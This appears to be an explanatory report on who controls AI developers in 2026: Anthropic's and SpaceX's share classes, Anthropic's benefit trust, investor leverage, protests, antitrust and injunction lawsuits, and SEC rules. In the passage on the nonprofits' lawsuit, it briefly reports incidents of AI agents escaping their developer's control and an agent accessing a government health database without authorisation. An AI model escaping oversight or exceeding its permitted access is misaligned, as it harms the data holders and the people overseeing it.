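In theory, investors have the most power over a company before they buy its shares, when it still has to persuade them to invest. Two very large stock market listings tested this in 2026. SpaceX, which owns the developer of the chatbot Grok, began trading in June, and Anthropic, which develops the Claude models, began trading on 19 November. The founders of both companies kept control. Overseers of investment funds objected to Elon Musk's power at SpaceX but won no visible concession. Anthropic's earlier investors gave up a board seat that the company had created for them.

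### Anthropic's five classes of stock

Anthropic is a public benefit corporation whose stated purpose is the responsible development of advanced AI for humanity's long-term benefit. Anthropic's *Form S-1 Registration Statement* (2026), the preliminary prospectus for the listing, divides the company's stock into five classes. In the table below, the "general vote" covers most matters put to shareholders, including the election of three of the seven directors.

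| Class | Main holders | Voting power | Claim on profits |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | Public investors and the founders | One vote per share, 49.9% of the general vote in total | Yes |
| N | Business partners such as Amazon and Google | None, except where the law requires it | Yes |
| F | A company owned by the seven founders (one share) | 50.1% of the general vote | No |
| T | The Long-Term Benefit Trust (one share) | Elects four of the seven directors | No |
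| E | Employees other than the founders | Certain limited matters only | No |

The single Class F share separates control from ownership more completely than the founders' shares at Alphabet and Meta do. Those founders lose votes when they sell, but Anthropic's founders keep 50.1% of the general vote however much stock they sell or the company issues. Lichtenberg (2026) reports in *Anthropic’s dual-class share structure borrows ideas from Mark Zuckerberg, Elon Musk* that each founder owns about 240 million Class A shares. Together, the seven founders own roughly 10% of the company. Each has pledged to give away 80% of their stake, which would leave the group with about 2% of the company and the same majority of the general vote.

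If most of the founders cannot agree on how to vote the Class F share, its votes are divided in the same proportions as the Class A votes, so ordinary shareholders could decide the issue. The share disappears if fewer than three founders remain for 90 days in the company that holds it. According to KSL's *Who controls powerful AI?*, directors would then serve staggered three-year terms, with about a third of the board up for election each year. Outside shareholders would therefore still be unable to replace the board quickly.

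### What the trust controls

The Long-Term Benefit Trust has up to five trustees, none of whom has a financial stake in Anthropic. Its power to choose directors grew in stages, and since February 2026 it has had the right to elect four of the company's seven directors, according to *Anthropic After the IPO* (Zinner, 2026). Anthropic's board chose the first trustees in 2023. Trustees now choose their own successors and serve one-year terms that they can renew indefinitely.

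Only the chair, the global health executive Neil "Buddy" Shah, remains from the original five trustees. At the time of the October filing, the other trustees were Richard Fontaine, who runs a national security think tank, Ben Bernanke, a former chairman of the Federal Reserve, and the physicist Christopher Stubbs, and one place was vacant. Mowshowitz (2026), in *Anthropic Files Its S-1*, considers the trust a good governance body but not an AI safety body. The original trustees included Paul Christiano, an AI safety researcher who has since joined the board of OpenAI's nonprofit.

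Accounts differ on how directly the trust can intervene. Bilanz's *Wer bei Anthropic vor dem Börsengang wirklich mitbestimmt* (2026) describes it as opaque and able to stop company decisions. But Popular AI's *Anthropic's IPO reveals who will really control Claude* (2026) reports that, according to the prospectus, the trust has no authority over daily management or strategy. Both descriptions can be true if the trust acts through the directors it elects. Under the charter in force before the listing, Anthropic also had to warn the trust before certain steps, such as transferring a sufficiently capable model to someone else, which would give the trustees time to consult or replace directors.

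It is less clear who would decide whether Anthropic releases a dangerous model. In *As Anthropic Goes Public, Who Has the Power to Stop an AI* (Stokel-Walker, 2026), law scholar Kevin Frazier did not recall any explicit requirement to leave such a decision to the board. At OpenAI, a committee of the nonprofit has written authority to halt a release.

The trust does not always use its power. In early October 2026, one of the four board seats it can fill had been empty since a director resigned in May. This left the board split evenly between directors chosen by the trust and directors chosen by shareholders, and Dario Amodei, the chief executive and a founder, could break most ties.

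### What ordinary shareholders can decide

Anthropic warned buyers of Class A shares that their votes would generally not affect the result. These shareholders can vote on three directors and on shareholder proposals, but the founders can outvote them on both. Delaware law gives a class of shareholders a separate vote on charter changes that would harm its particular rights, which offers limited protection against the founders making the terms worse.

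Outside shareholders' opinions will at least be easier to measure than at Alphabet, because the founders' special share casts a known number of votes. If the founders opposed a proposal and every Class A share voted, official support of 25% would mean that about half of the Class A votes were in favour (25 ÷ 49.9). Support among outside shareholders would be somewhat higher, because the Class A total includes the founders' own Class A shares.

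The fixed block of votes also makes it harder to bring a proposal back. Under the current version of Rule 14a-8, a topic needs 25% of the votes cast on its third vote to be sure of returning. At Anthropic that would require about half of the Class A votes, or 56% of those cast if a fifth of the Class A shares did not vote. Someone who bought at the listing must also hold the shares for at least a year before filing a proposal, and by then the SEC may have abolished the rule.

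Delaware law lets shareholders with at least $2 million of stock in a listed public benefit corporation sue its directors for failing to balance profit with the public purpose, a right that investors in most companies lack. An investor worried about safety could bring such a claim, but would probably lose unless the directors had a conflict of interest or had barely considered the question. Directors must weigh the public benefit, but they have wide discretion over the result.

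### Who can overrule the trust

When Anthropic first described the trust in 2023, in *The Long-Term Benefit Trust*, it said that "failsafe" provisions allowed a large enough supermajority of stockholders to change the trust without the trustees' consent. The required majority would rise as the trust gained power. Anthropic reasoned that an experimental structure might need correcting, but should become harder to undo as the stakes grew.

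Anthropic did not publish the required majorities. AI Lab Watch's *Maybe Anthropic's Long-Term Benefit Trust is powerless* argued that Anthropic had not shown that the trust could do anything stockholders disliked. If investors could dissolve the trust whenever it opposed them, its control of the board would give it little power.

The charter in force shortly before the listing contained no such override. *Anthropic's corporate structure* (loops, 2026) found that converting the trust's special stock into ordinary stock required the trust's consent and supermajorities of several shareholder classes. The author inferred that any power to dissolve the trust must be in the trust agreement, which was not public.

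The structure after the listing includes a check on the trust, but outside investors cannot use it on their own. Mowshowitz concludes from the prospectus that the founders can overrule the trust if employees agree. Employees' Class E shares exist for this kind of decision, since they carry votes only on a few matters, including what Popular AI calls "specified protections".

Public shareholders therefore seem to have lost any realistic power to dissolve or amend the trust. They hold at most 49.9% of the general vote, so they could not reach a simple majority without the founders, let alone a supermajority. If the rules count Class A votes separately, public shareholders might be able to block a change, but they could not pass one that founders and staff opposed.

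This makes the trust more independent of investors than it was in 2023, but no more independent of the founders. Employees could protect the trust by refusing to support an override. But they might instead side with the founders, as nearly all of OpenAI's staff sided with Sam Altman in 2023. That would be especially likely if the trust's directors had held back a product that would raise the value of employees' shares.

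### Musk's control of SpaceX

SpaceX became an AI developer in February 2026, when it acquired xAI, Musk's AI company. Its structure is simpler than Anthropic's, with one vote for each Class A share and ten for each Class B share. Musk held 12.3% of the Class A shares and 93.6% of the Class B shares, according to investingLive's *SpaceX files for Nasdaq IPO with Musk retaining 85.1% voting control* (2026). His 85.1% of the votes implies that Class B shares carry about 90% of the total.

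Musk could keep control of the board even if he lost his majority of the total vote. Under SpaceX's *Amendment No. 1 to Form S-1 Registration Statement* (2026), Class B shareholders separately elect a majority of the directors. Musk chooses that majority as long as he holds most of the Class B votes, however many Class A shares the company issues. He also chooses the remaining directors while he holds most of the combined votes. SpaceX has no outside body with a role like that of Anthropic's trust.

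SpaceX is incorporated in Texas, which allows companies to restrict shareholders more tightly than Delaware does. According to Wang, provisions described in excerpts from the company's filing could limit shareholders' influence over board elections, send some legal disputes to arbitration and restrict where investors could bring claims. In arbitration, a private decision-maker rules instead of a judge, usually without a public hearing.

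Limits on lawsuits matter particularly at a company where the founder cannot lose a vote. Investors used public court cases to stop Meta's first plan for non-voting shares and pause its second, and Alphabet set up its risk committee under a court settlement. Similar claims could be harder to bring against SpaceX. Texas allows companies to require a 3% stake for derivative suits, which would be $52.5 billion of stock at the $1.75 trillion valuation SpaceX was seeking.

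Texas offers similar limits on shareholder proposals. Under a 2025 law, certain listed companies can require a filer to hold $1 million of stock or 3% of the voting shares, and to solicit support from holders of at least 67% of the votes. Musk has about 85% of the votes at SpaceX, so if the company applied these rules, a filer would have to solicit his support. A small religious order could not then file a proposal there the way the Sisters of St. Joseph did at Amazon.

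### What investors asked for before the listings

Fund overseers wrote to SpaceX before it listed to object to its plans, according to Fortune (2026). They argued that giving Musk 79% of the votes on 42% of the equity violated the principle of one share, one vote. They also objected that only Class B votes could remove him as chief executive, chairman or director. Musk held most of those votes, so he could be removed only if he voted against himself. The overseers predicted that he would make SpaceX a "controlled company", which would exempt it from some stock exchange rules on independent directors.

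SpaceX did exactly that, and Musk's voting power did not fall. The May filing put it at 85.1%. The 79% figure, which The Next Web's *SpaceX’s public IPO filing confirms Musk and insiders retain dominant voting control* (2026) also reported in April, may be based on a different share count. The fund overseers obtained no visible concessions on the points they raised in public.

The Information's *Anthropic Prepares Supervoting Power for Founders as it Readies for Mega-IPO* reported in August 2026 that Anthropic wanted to protect its leaders, who had not previously had extra votes, from outside shareholder pressure. The next month, Anthropic asked its existing shareholders, the only investors with a formal say, to approve extra votes for its co-founders, according to The Information's *Anthropic Seeks Palantir-Style Voting Control for Seven Co-Founders Ahead of IPO*.

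The shareholders evidently agreed, because a Delaware company cannot amend its charter in this way without their vote. By agreeing, they also gave up a board seat. When Anthropic set up the trust, it promised investors in that funding round and later ones their own director, to represent their views "on the board into the future". Yasmin Razavi still appeared to hold that seat in October 2026, but after the listing the founders and the trust could together elect every director.

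Early investors may have accepted this because they gained far more from the listing than from one seat in seven. It gave them shares they could eventually sell on an exchange, in a company then expected to be worth about $1.5 trillion. Those who shared the founders' aims may also have wanted the founders to keep control. The founders' 50.1% was unchanged in the final prospectus, whatever new buyers said in private between the October filing and the November listing.

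### Why refusing to buy is a weak threat

An investor's refusal to invest puts pressure on a company only if the company needs the money and cannot easily get it elsewhere. Anthropic raised about $81 billion from the public at $83 a share, before the banks running the sale bought extra shares. The shares closed at $88.91 on the second day of trading. Axios' *Anthropic IPO storylines to watch* (2026) had suggested that Anthropic's legal duty to balance profit with a public purpose might lead some investors to pay less. Even if some did, the company sold all the shares on offer.

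Anthropic could also have waited. By Mowshowitz's reading of the prospectus, it already had $131 billion on hand. It has contractual commitments of roughly $900 billion, nearly all for computing, but only $70.7 billion of that falls due in the 12 months after September 2026. It would not have run short of cash if a few pension funds had stayed away.

Demand from individual investors also protected SpaceX. The company planned to raise up to $75 billion and set aside 30% of the shares for individuals, an unusually large portion. Individuals are much harder to organise than pension funds, and many presumably wanted the shares because of Musk. A boycott by institutions would have had to overcome this demand, as well as each institution's temptation to leave the boycott to others.

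Past returns make it even harder for investors to refuse shares with unequal votes. Jay Ritter, a finance professor whose data Lichtenberg cites, studied technology listings from 1980 onwards. In the three years after listing, companies with several share classes outperformed similar stocks by about 19 percentage points, while those with a single class trailed by 2.4 points. Unequal votes may not have caused the difference, since founders of the most promising companies are best placed to demand control. But a fund manager who refuses such shares on principle may have to explain to clients why they missed the gains.

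Index rules also weaken the threat not to buy, because an index fund must buy shares in a new company once the index admits it, whatever the fund's managers think of the voting structure. A pension fund could refuse to buy SpaceX at the listing and still become an owner weeks or months later through its index funds, perhaps at a higher price. Other investors know that index funds will have to buy, which gives them more reason to buy at the listing. The index funds pay whoever sells them the shares, but the expected demand helps the company get a good price when it lists.

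Index providers could act on investors' behalf by excluding companies whose shares carry unequal votes. S&P Dow Jones Indices barred most new companies with several share classes from the S&P 500 in 2017, but it lifted the bar in 2023. New rules for adding companies to indexes came into use around SpaceX's listing, and Axios expected Anthropic and OpenAI to benefit because investors would already have seen the rules applied. A pension fund can commission a custom index that leaves a company out, but the fund's returns will then differ from the market's, and the difference could be large for a company worth well over $1 trillion.

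The investors who have leverage before they buy shares are mostly a few large ones negotiating in private. Anthropic's investors obtained their board seat that way in 2023. In 2025 OpenAI's funders made their money conditional on the company adopting a new corporate structure by a deadline. By the time a company sells shares to the public, it has usually fixed the terms, and each buyer can only accept them or not buy.

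### Suppliers who also own shares

Some of Anthropic's largest outside shareholders also sell it computing power. Amazon owned 14.6% of Anthropic's stock after the listing and Google owned 13.4%, according to Zinner's account of the final prospectus. An earlier document caps Amazon's stake at 12%, so it probably counts the shares differently. Seven companies also bought $26 billion of stock privately alongside the public offering: Google, Nvidia, AMD, Broadcom, Micron, Microsoft and an arm of the chipmaker TSMC.

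The suppliers' new shares are all Class N, which give them no say in general votes. If a supplier sells its shares to an unaffiliated buyer, they become Class A shares with one vote each. This reduces the voting power of other Class A holders, but not that of the founders.

The suppliers' leverage comes from contracts. Rijo (2026), in *Anthropic IPO exhibits show 9% interest on Broadcom's $42bn chip notes*, reports that Google could make $30 billion of funding depend on revenue targets. AMD had promised to buy up to $5 billion of stock as Anthropic received and deployed AMD's chips. Broadcom supplies equipment and offers to lend Anthropic some of the money to pay for it. A company that can delay funding or withhold chips has more power over an AI developer than a pension fund with an advisory vote.

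The private sale reduced some of that power. Google and AMD paid $12.5 billion at once, which lowered their conditional funding commitments by the same amount. Zinner also cautions that having contractual rights does not show that a supplier has used them to press Anthropic. If suppliers did use them, the terms above would push the company to increase revenue and install more chips, but none of the terms reward it for delaying a model to test it.

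Anthropic and SpaceX depend on each other. Axios' *Elon Musk's SpaceX IPO filing is out* (2026) reported that Anthropic pays SpaceX $1.25 billion a month for computing power. That comes to $15 billion a year, compared with SpaceX's total revenue of $18.67 billion in 2025. Musk competes with Anthropic through Grok, but cutting Anthropic off would be very costly for SpaceX.

### Is it safer to answer to investors?

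Open MIC, the nonprofit that coordinated the Rekognition proposals at Amazon, argues that multi-class shares remove founders' accountability. Investors carry most of the financial risk but cannot dismiss the people who run the company. Multi-class shares also weaken advisory proposals, since managers have less reason to negotiate with a filer whose allies cannot vote out a director.

Anthropic's case for limiting investors' power starts from the same facts. Only shareholders can elect, remove and sue directors, so directors tend to put shareholders' financial interests first. Customers, workers and suppliers can bargain for better terms, but members of the public who might suffer from a dangerous AI system have no contract with its developer. Anthropic expected harms to the public to be unusually large and the law to lag behind them, so it wanted most directors to answer partly to trustees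 with no money at stake. *Anthropic Long-Term Benefit Trust* (Harvard Law School Forum on Corporate Governance, 2023), written by lawyers who helped design the trust, also traces it to the founders' belief that AI might soon become immensely powerful.

That argument is reasonable for the trust but weaker for the founders' share, which Anthropic added three years later. The trustees give up any financial interest in the company, whereas the founders each own shares worth about $20 billion at the listing price. Anthropic says the founders are "distinctly equipped to be stewards of our mission". Their pledges to give away most of their wealth partly support this, but investors have no guarantee that their future judgement will be sound.

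Founder control also does not remove commercial pressure. The founders can ignore a shareholder who wants faster growth, but they may choose it anyway, because Anthropic has to earn enough to pay for its computing commitments and competes with companies that may be less cautious. In Mowshowitz's reading, the prospectus plays down the company's willingness to make real sacrifices for safety, and Anthropic will not slow development unless the whole industry does. Its plan depends on using AI to improve AI, and it expects to lose to its competitors if it fails at this.

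The safety argument is even weaker at SpaceX. Musk could use his votes to protect a costly decision to delay a Grok model, or just as easily a decision to release it too early. Nobody outside his control can elect directors who would disagree with him.

### The Ben & Jerry's problem

Jesse Fried and Reiter, whose criticism of OpenAI's nonprofit came up earlier, worry about guardians as well as founders. Guardians who answer to no investor may restrain a company too little or too much. Their example is Ben & Jerry's. When Unilever bought the ice cream maker in 2000, it agreed to leave the brand's social mission to an independent board that Unilever's shareholders could not replace.

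In 2021 Ben & Jerry's announced that it would stop selling ice cream in the Israeli-occupied Palestinian territories. Several US states responded by ordering their pension funds to sell or stop buying Unilever shares. Ben & Jerry's was a small part of Unilever, but the backlash affected the whole group, while its independent directors lost little. The board's decision harmed Unilever's investors and did not stop the sales, because in 2022 Unilever sold the Israeli business, over the independent board's objections, to a local company that continued them.

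Whether the board was wrong depends partly on one's view of the occupation, and a reader who supported the boycott may think Unilever's shareholders should have borne the cost. The structural problem remains either way. An AI company's guardians could block a valuable model over a mistaken fear, or over a political cause unrelated to safety, and investors could not replace them. Trustees could also be too timid. Frazier calls relying on five people's judgement "a gamble of sorts on the character of those individuals", and notes that the founders' part in choosing the first trustees raises questions about their independence.

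Fried and Reiter favoured Anthropic's original design because a large enough majority of shareholders could dissolve the trust. Investors could not have done so over every disagreement, but they could have acted if the trustees went badly wrong. That safeguard now appears to depend on the founders and staff, who, like investors, have money at stake and so might well stop trustees from ruining the company. But if the founders shared the trustees' mistake, outside shareholders could do little except sell their shares.

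## Street protests, hunger strikes, boycotts and lawsuits against AI developers

Campaigners who own little or no stock have pressed AI developers for changes ranging from publishing safety reports on time to halting development. Four such campaigns in 2025 and 2026 won publicity and at most small concessions, and none made a company halt development. A company can publish a report or turn down a contract on its own, but if it alone slows development, its competitors gain. Companies that agree to slow down together might break the law, and four subscribers to AI services are suing over an alleged agreement of this kind.

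### PauseAI and Google's late safety report

The Dutch entrepreneur Joep Meindertsma founded PauseAI, a network of local protest groups, in 2023. According to Transformer's *A brief guide to the groups protesting over AI*, PauseAI wants a temporary pause in training the most powerful general AI systems. In its 2025 campaign against Google DeepMind, it asked for much less.

At a summit in Seoul in May 2024, Google and other developers promised to report publicly on the capabilities and risks of their most advanced models. Google released Gemini 2.5 Pro in March 2025 but took about three weeks to publish a model card, a document describing a model and its safety tests. Google had labelled the first version "experimental", so the dispute was partly about when a model counts as released. About 60 people joined a PauseAI protest in London on 30 June 2025, complaining that AI companies faced less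 regulation than sandwich shops.

In late August, 60 British parliamentarians signed an open letter, coordinated by PauseAI, accusing Google of breaking its promise. They wanted a clear definition of deployment, a timetable for future safety reports, and the names of the outside bodies that test each model. Google replied that it was meeting its commitments and that outside testers, including the UK government's AI Security Institute, had examined Gemini 2.5.

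Google never admitted a breach. It published safety documents for its next flagship model, Gemini 3 Pro, around its release that November. The campaign may have contributed to this, but new European Union rules for general-purpose AI had taken effect in August and gave Google another reason to be prompt.

### QuitGPT

QuitGPT, a boycott of OpenAI that began in early 2026, also made demands that the company could meet alone. Futurism reports that the campaign's complaints included a $25 million donation by OpenAI's president, Greg Brockman, to a political fund supporting Donald Trump, and the use of a ChatGPT-based tool in recruitment by US Immigration and Customs Enforcement (ICE). In an interview published as *Raving Against the Machine*, the organisers said they would end the boycott only when OpenAI's executives stopped funding Trump and the technology industry's political groups, and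 the company refused to let its AI be used for mass surveillance of Americans or lethal autonomous weapons.

The organisers believe the most effective boycotts are "narrow and easy", according to Resist and Unsubscribe, a wider campaign against technology companies. Cancelling ChatGPT is easy, but it is less clear how many people did so. Everything-PR's *Greg Brockman MAGA Donations* (2026) reported in June that QuitGPT was claiming 700,000 pledges, but a copy of QuitGPT's website shows its total includes people who only shared the campaign on social media. A news summary, Particle.news' *QuitGPT Pushes ChatGPT Cancellations Over Brockman Donation to Trump PAC*, reported just over 17,000 sign-ups and found no independent proof of mass cancellations.

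Even 700,000 cancellations would have been a small loss for OpenAI. In February 2026 ChatGPT had 900 million weekly users and 50 million paying subscribers, and OpenAI's revenue was running at $25 billion a year, according to *The Inference Bottleneck* (2026). If all 700,000 people had cancelled a $20 monthly subscription, OpenAI would have lost $168 million a year, or about 0.7% of its revenue. If only the 17,000 had cancelled, it would have lost about $4 million a year.

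AI companies also lose many customers without a boycott. *Harvard finds just 2.9% of Americans pay for AI* (Lisa, 2026) describes a study of card payments in which the four largest providers kept only 20% to 45% of their subscribers for a year. If OpenAI keeps 45% and the American figures hold worldwide, it would lose 27.5 million of its 50 million subscribers a year, or about 75,000 a day. At that rate, 700,000 cancellations would equal about nine days of ordinary losses.

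Users reacted sharply at the end of February, when OpenAI agreed to supply the Pentagon after Anthropic had refused the Pentagon's terms. *ChatGPT Uninstalls Surge Amidst Deal With US Department of War* (Lee, 2026) gives estimates from the data company Sensor Tower. On Saturday 28 February, Americans uninstalled ChatGPT almost four times as often as the day before. Anthropic's Claude became the most popular iPhone app in the United States, and on 2 March it passed ChatGPT in daily US downloads for the first time.

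But ChatGPT's audience hardly shrank. Its daily US users fell by 13% on the Saturday, but some of that may have been a normal weekend dip, since the number was only 2% lower than the week before. Worldwide, daily users rose by 3% on the Monday, and ChatGPT's mobile audience was still 60 times as large as Claude's. The data firm Similarweb warned that politics might not fully explain the rush to Claude, according to Invezz's *ChatGPT uninstalls surge as OpenAI defence deal fuels app backlash* (2026).

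QuitGPT had already been running for weeks, so the Pentagon deal explains the timing of users' departures better than the campaign does, though the campaign may still have encouraged angry users to leave. Amid the backlash, which The Philadelphia Inquirer (2026) covered, Sam Altman admitted that OpenAI had rushed the deal and that it looked "opportunistic and sloppy". He said OpenAI would add contract wording against the intentional surveillance of Americans, which partly met one of QuitGPT's demands. The donations were the Brockmans' own money, so OpenAI could not simply cancel them. In June the campaign was still urging people to delete ChatGPT (Caswell, 2026, *A growing youth movement wants people to delete ChatGPT*).

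### The hunger strikes of September 2025

The hunger strikers wanted companies to stop developing more powerful AI. Guido Reichstadter, a co-founder of the protest group Stop AI, began fasting outside Anthropic's San Francisco headquarters in early September 2025. Wilkins reports in *Anti-AI Activist on Day Three of Hunger Strike Outside Anthropic’s Headquarters* that Reichstadter called on the company's managers, directors and employees to stop their "reckless actions" immediately and repair the harm already done. His fast lasted 30 days. Pi and colleagues, who studied disputes over AI, found no report that Anthropic ever spoke to him.

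Two other activists, Michaël Trazzi and Denys Sheremet, fasted outside Google DeepMind's London office. Trazzi made a more limited request, asking Demis Hassabis to say publicly that DeepMind would stop developing frontier models if all the other major AI companies agreed to do the same. DeepMind answered with a general statement about the benefits of AI and the importance of safety. The strikes drew press coverage, but neither company changed its plans.

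### Why a company is unlikely to slow down alone

Reichstadter demanded that Anthropic act whatever its competitors did, while Trazzi was willing to let Google wait for its own. To see why this matters, suppose two companies, A and B, each choose whether to race ahead or slow down. The numbers show how good each outcome is for each company.

| | B slows down | B races |
|---|---|---|
| **A slows down** | A gets 3, B gets 3 | A gets 1, B gets 4 |
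| **A races** | A gets 4, B gets 1 | A gets 2, B gets 2 |

If B slows down, A gets 4 by racing and 3 by slowing down. If B races, A gets 2 by racing and 1 by slowing down. A does better by racing in either case, and so does B. They both race and get 2 each, although they would have got 3 each if both had slowed down. This is a collective action problem, in which each party acts sensibly on its own but they end up with a result that nobody prefers.

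Pressure on only one company does not end the race. Suppose protests or boycotts take 1.5 points from company A whenever it races. A now does better by slowing down, but company B still does better by racing, so A gets 1 and B gets 4. Development continues at the company the campaigners left alone. If both companies face the same pressure, both slow down. A boycott like QuitGPT is especially weak here because most people who give up one chatbot will probably switch to another. Their switching can reward a company for refusing a military contract, as it seems to have rewarded Anthropic, but it does not slow the industry.

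Trazzi's conditional promise avoids part of the problem, since Google would give up nothing while its competitors kept racing. But if all the companies made the same promise, each could still gain by secretly breaking it (4 points instead of 3), so they would need a way to check on one another.

The numbers are only an illustration, and executives who fear a catastrophe may see the choice differently. If A values being the only company to race at 2.5 rather than 4, it would rather slow down whenever it trusts B to do so, which would make promises more useful. Some people in the industry seem to recognise the problem. In July 2026 senior employees of several leading AI companies signed a statement acknowledging "intense competitive pressure not to unilaterally slow" development, according to Huamani (2026), in *Lawsuit says Anthropic, OpenAI, SpaceXAI and Google made illegal agreement*.

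### Can the companies lawfully agree to slow down?

On 12 September 2026 Anthropic's Dario Amodei published an essay urging the industry to cooperate on slowing AI progress so that safety work could catch up. Altman, Hassabis and Elon Musk publicly supported his proposals the same day. Trazzi had requested something similar a year earlier, though supporting a slowdown falls short of promising to stop. The hunger strikes probably had little to do with the proposals or the support for them. Associated Press' *Lawsuit claims Anthropic, OpenAI, SpaceXAI and Google violated antitrust laws* (2026) attributes the debate to growing concern about AI escaping human control.

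Six days later, four people who pay for ChatGPT, Claude, Grok or Gemini sued Anthropic, OpenAI, SpaceXAI and Google in a federal court in California. They want to represent all paying subscribers in the country. They argue that the companies illegally agreed to slow down, which would leave subscribers with less for their money. They do not object to a company slowing down on its own, or to companies asking the government for regulation or an exemption from antitrust law, which restricts agreements between competitors.

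The plaintiffs must first prove that the companies had an agreement. Four executives publicly supporting the same idea is weaker evidence than a private deal with dates and limits would be. But if the companies did make a deal, good intentions might not protect them. In 1978 the US Supreme Court struck down an engineering society's ban on competitive bidding, rejecting its argument that price competition would lead to unsafe buildings. An agreement to share safety test results would be easier to defend than one to delay better products.

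Amodei had foreseen the difficulty and asked the government for "a narrow waiver for certain kinds of safety conversations". Altman replied that the companies need not wait for an exemption to begin work. President Trump rejected the calls for regulation. Campaigners who want a joint slowdown may therefore be asking for something the companies cannot legally arrange by themselves, at least until a court or the government clarifies the law.

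### The suit to stop five developers

A court order could bind several companies at once without any agreement between them. On 12 November 2026, four nonprofits sued Anthropic, Google, Meta, OpenAI and SpaceX's AI business in a California state court. The plaintiffs are Public Citizen, the Irreplaceable Education Fund, Heat Initiative and the Alliance for Secure AI. Swenson (2026) reports in *Advocacy groups sue AI giants to freeze new models* that they want a judge to stop the companies from developing or deploying new AI models.

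The groups rely on California's Unfair Competition Law, which covers many kinds of unlawful and unfair business practices. The practices they call unlawful include building AI that improves itself and developing artificial general intelligence, according to Bot Mutiny's *Nonprofits Sue OpenAI, Anthropic, Google, Meta to Freeze Frontier AI* (2026).

Much of the plaintiffs' evidence comes from the companies. Irreplaceable Education Fund's *Complaint for Injunctive Relief for Violations of the Unfair Competition Law* (2026) quotes Amodei's estimate of a 25% chance that AI's future goes "really, really badly". It cites a warning in Anthropic's prospectus that the whole insurance industry might be unable to cover the harm from a catastrophic AI incident. The complaint also cites recent events, including the escape of OpenAI's AI agents in July and an agent's unauthorised access to an Australian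 government health database.

Lawsuits to halt AI development face serious obstacles. Under the Unfair Competition Law, private plaintiffs must show that they lost money or property because of the practice they challenge, which is hard to do for a catastrophe that has not happened. The recent incidents are more concrete, but most of the victims were other organisations. A judge may also hesitate to halt an industry when Congress has passed no law requiring it. Even a complete victory would leave developers outside the case free to continue, including those in China.

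No defendant had filed a response by 13 November, and no court had ruled, so the suit had produced no measurable effect. The plaintiffs in this case are using executives' warnings about AI against their companies, and the subscribers are using executives' support for a slowdown. As an unintended result, company lawyers could reasonably conclude that their clients should say less about the dangers in public.

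### Lawful protest and disruption

Activists who want to stop AI development disagree about tactics. PauseAI says that Stop AI's founders set up their own group in 2024 because PauseAI's leaders would not let them take illegal direct action. In February 2025 police arrested three Stop AI protesters, including Reichstadter, after they blocked the doors of OpenAI's offices. Stop AI has also confronted people who share many of its fears. One protester interrupted a speech by Neil "Buddy" Shah, the chair of Anthropic's Long-Term Benefit Trust, and called him a murderer.

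PauseAI holds small, legal demonstrations. ControlAI, a more professional group, lobbies politicians and organises no demonstrations. It persuaded British parliamentarians to sign a statement on the risk that AI could cause human extinction. That statement is separate from the PauseAI letter about Google.

In November 2025, Stop AI alleged that a senior member had renounced nonviolence and assaulted a colleague who had stopped him from trying to buy weapons. OpenAI reportedly locked down its offices. Stop AI condemned the man's actions and said it had warned the authorities and AI companies. PauseAI's US branch responded that it did not work with Stop AI and was committed to nonviolence and obeying the law.

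Supporters of disruption can argue that polite requests have not slowed development and that the danger justifies breaking minor laws. But politicians are less likely to sign a letter from a group whose members block doors, and companies can treat disruptive protesters as a security problem rather than answer them. The cases here slightly favor moderate tactics, since Google gave PauseAI's allies a specific reply and Anthropic apparently gave Reichstadter none. However, PauseAI had asked for much less, so its tactics may not explain the difference.

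Legal protest has grown. The Contentious Politics of AI Network's *Monthly contestation updates* (2026) describes an early 2026 demonstration in London as the biggest anti-AI protest ever. Pull the Plug, one of the groups behind the year's London protests, wants citizens' assemblies to help decide how society governs AI. Companies could not grant that request, because it is really a request to governments.

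### Where campaigns against AI have succeeded

Other disputes over AI suggest why these campaigns achieved so little. Pi and colleagues found 87 candidate cases in research, news reports and a database of AI incidents, and kept the 43 in which people made specific demands of a company or public body. They sorted the outcomes into four levels: redress for individuals, changes to an AI system, wider changes to policy or institutions, and little or no change.

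Of the 43 disputes in the researchers' case table, 16 led to the full or partial withdrawal of a system or project, while six brought only a symbolic result or none. These numbers are not a success rate, partly because the researchers stopped adding cases once new ones revealed no new patterns. They count Google's exit from Project Maven as both a withdrawal and a policy change, even though the company's weapons pledge did not last.

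Campaigners won fastest when the harm was immediate, someone was clearly responsible and an easy alternative existed. In August 2020, an algorithm lowered nearly 40% of A-level grades, which British universities use for admissions. Students protested, and within days the government went back to the grades teachers had given. In 2024, residents of Peculiar, Missouri, stopped a $1.5 billion data centre by persuading the local board, the only authority they needed to convince, to change its land-use rules.

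The researchers placed Reichstadter's hunger strike in the lowest category, along with a 2023 open letter from the Future of Life Institute, a nonprofit, that called for a six-month pause in training the most powerful models. Thousands of people signed the letter, which started a wide debate about AI risk but did not lead to a pause. Its signatories were warning mainly about future harm and asking companies to give up what those companies most wanted to do.

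Companies and public bodies facing such demands tend to deny responsibility, play down the harm, restrict who may challenge them, defend the technology, withhold information, or make small and late concessions. When harm has not yet happened and a demand threatens an organisation's main interests, Pi and colleagues advise campaigners to collect evidence and win procedural safeguards before demanding that a system be withdrawn.

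PauseAI's campaign over safety reports came closest to following this advice, since prompt reports could give later campaigners better evidence. The incidents of 2026 have also made the harm less hypothetical, which is why the nonprofits opened their complaint with them. But the incidents have not reduced what the companies would lose by stopping.

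## United States rule changes that narrow shareholder pressure

In September 2026 the SEC proposed to abolish Rule 14a-8, which campaigners at Alphabet, Amazon and Microsoft had all relied on to put their proposals before other shareholders. By then the agency's staff had stopped settling disputes over which proposals a company may leave out, and had given the largest investors a reason to be careful in private meetings. Abolishing the rule would take little formal power from shareholders, because nearly all proposals are advisory, but it would make it much more expensive for a small investor to put a proposal before the others.

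### How the rule decides what reaches the ballot

Of the thirteen grounds on which a company may exclude a proposal, companies and filers argue most about "ordinary business". The Congressional Research Service describes two tests. Under the first, a company may exclude a proposal about matters for managers, such as hiring staff or choosing suppliers, unless it raises a social issue important enough to go beyond daily business. Under the second, a company may exclude even a proposal on an important issue if it tries to "micromanage" the company. For example, SEC staff said in 2019 that a company could exclude a request for annual reports on short-, medium- and long-term emissions targets, but not a request to report whether and how it planned to reduce its contribution to climate change. This may be one reason filers of AI proposals so often ask for a general report.

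The strictness of these tests has depended on which party held the White House. Under the 2019 guidance, staff considered whether an issue mattered to the particular company, so an energy company might have to include a climate proposal that a software company could exclude. In 2021, under President Biden, staff began to consider whether the issue mattered to society. In February 2025 they returned to the company-specific test. AI proposals should pass that test more easily at companies whose future depends on AI.

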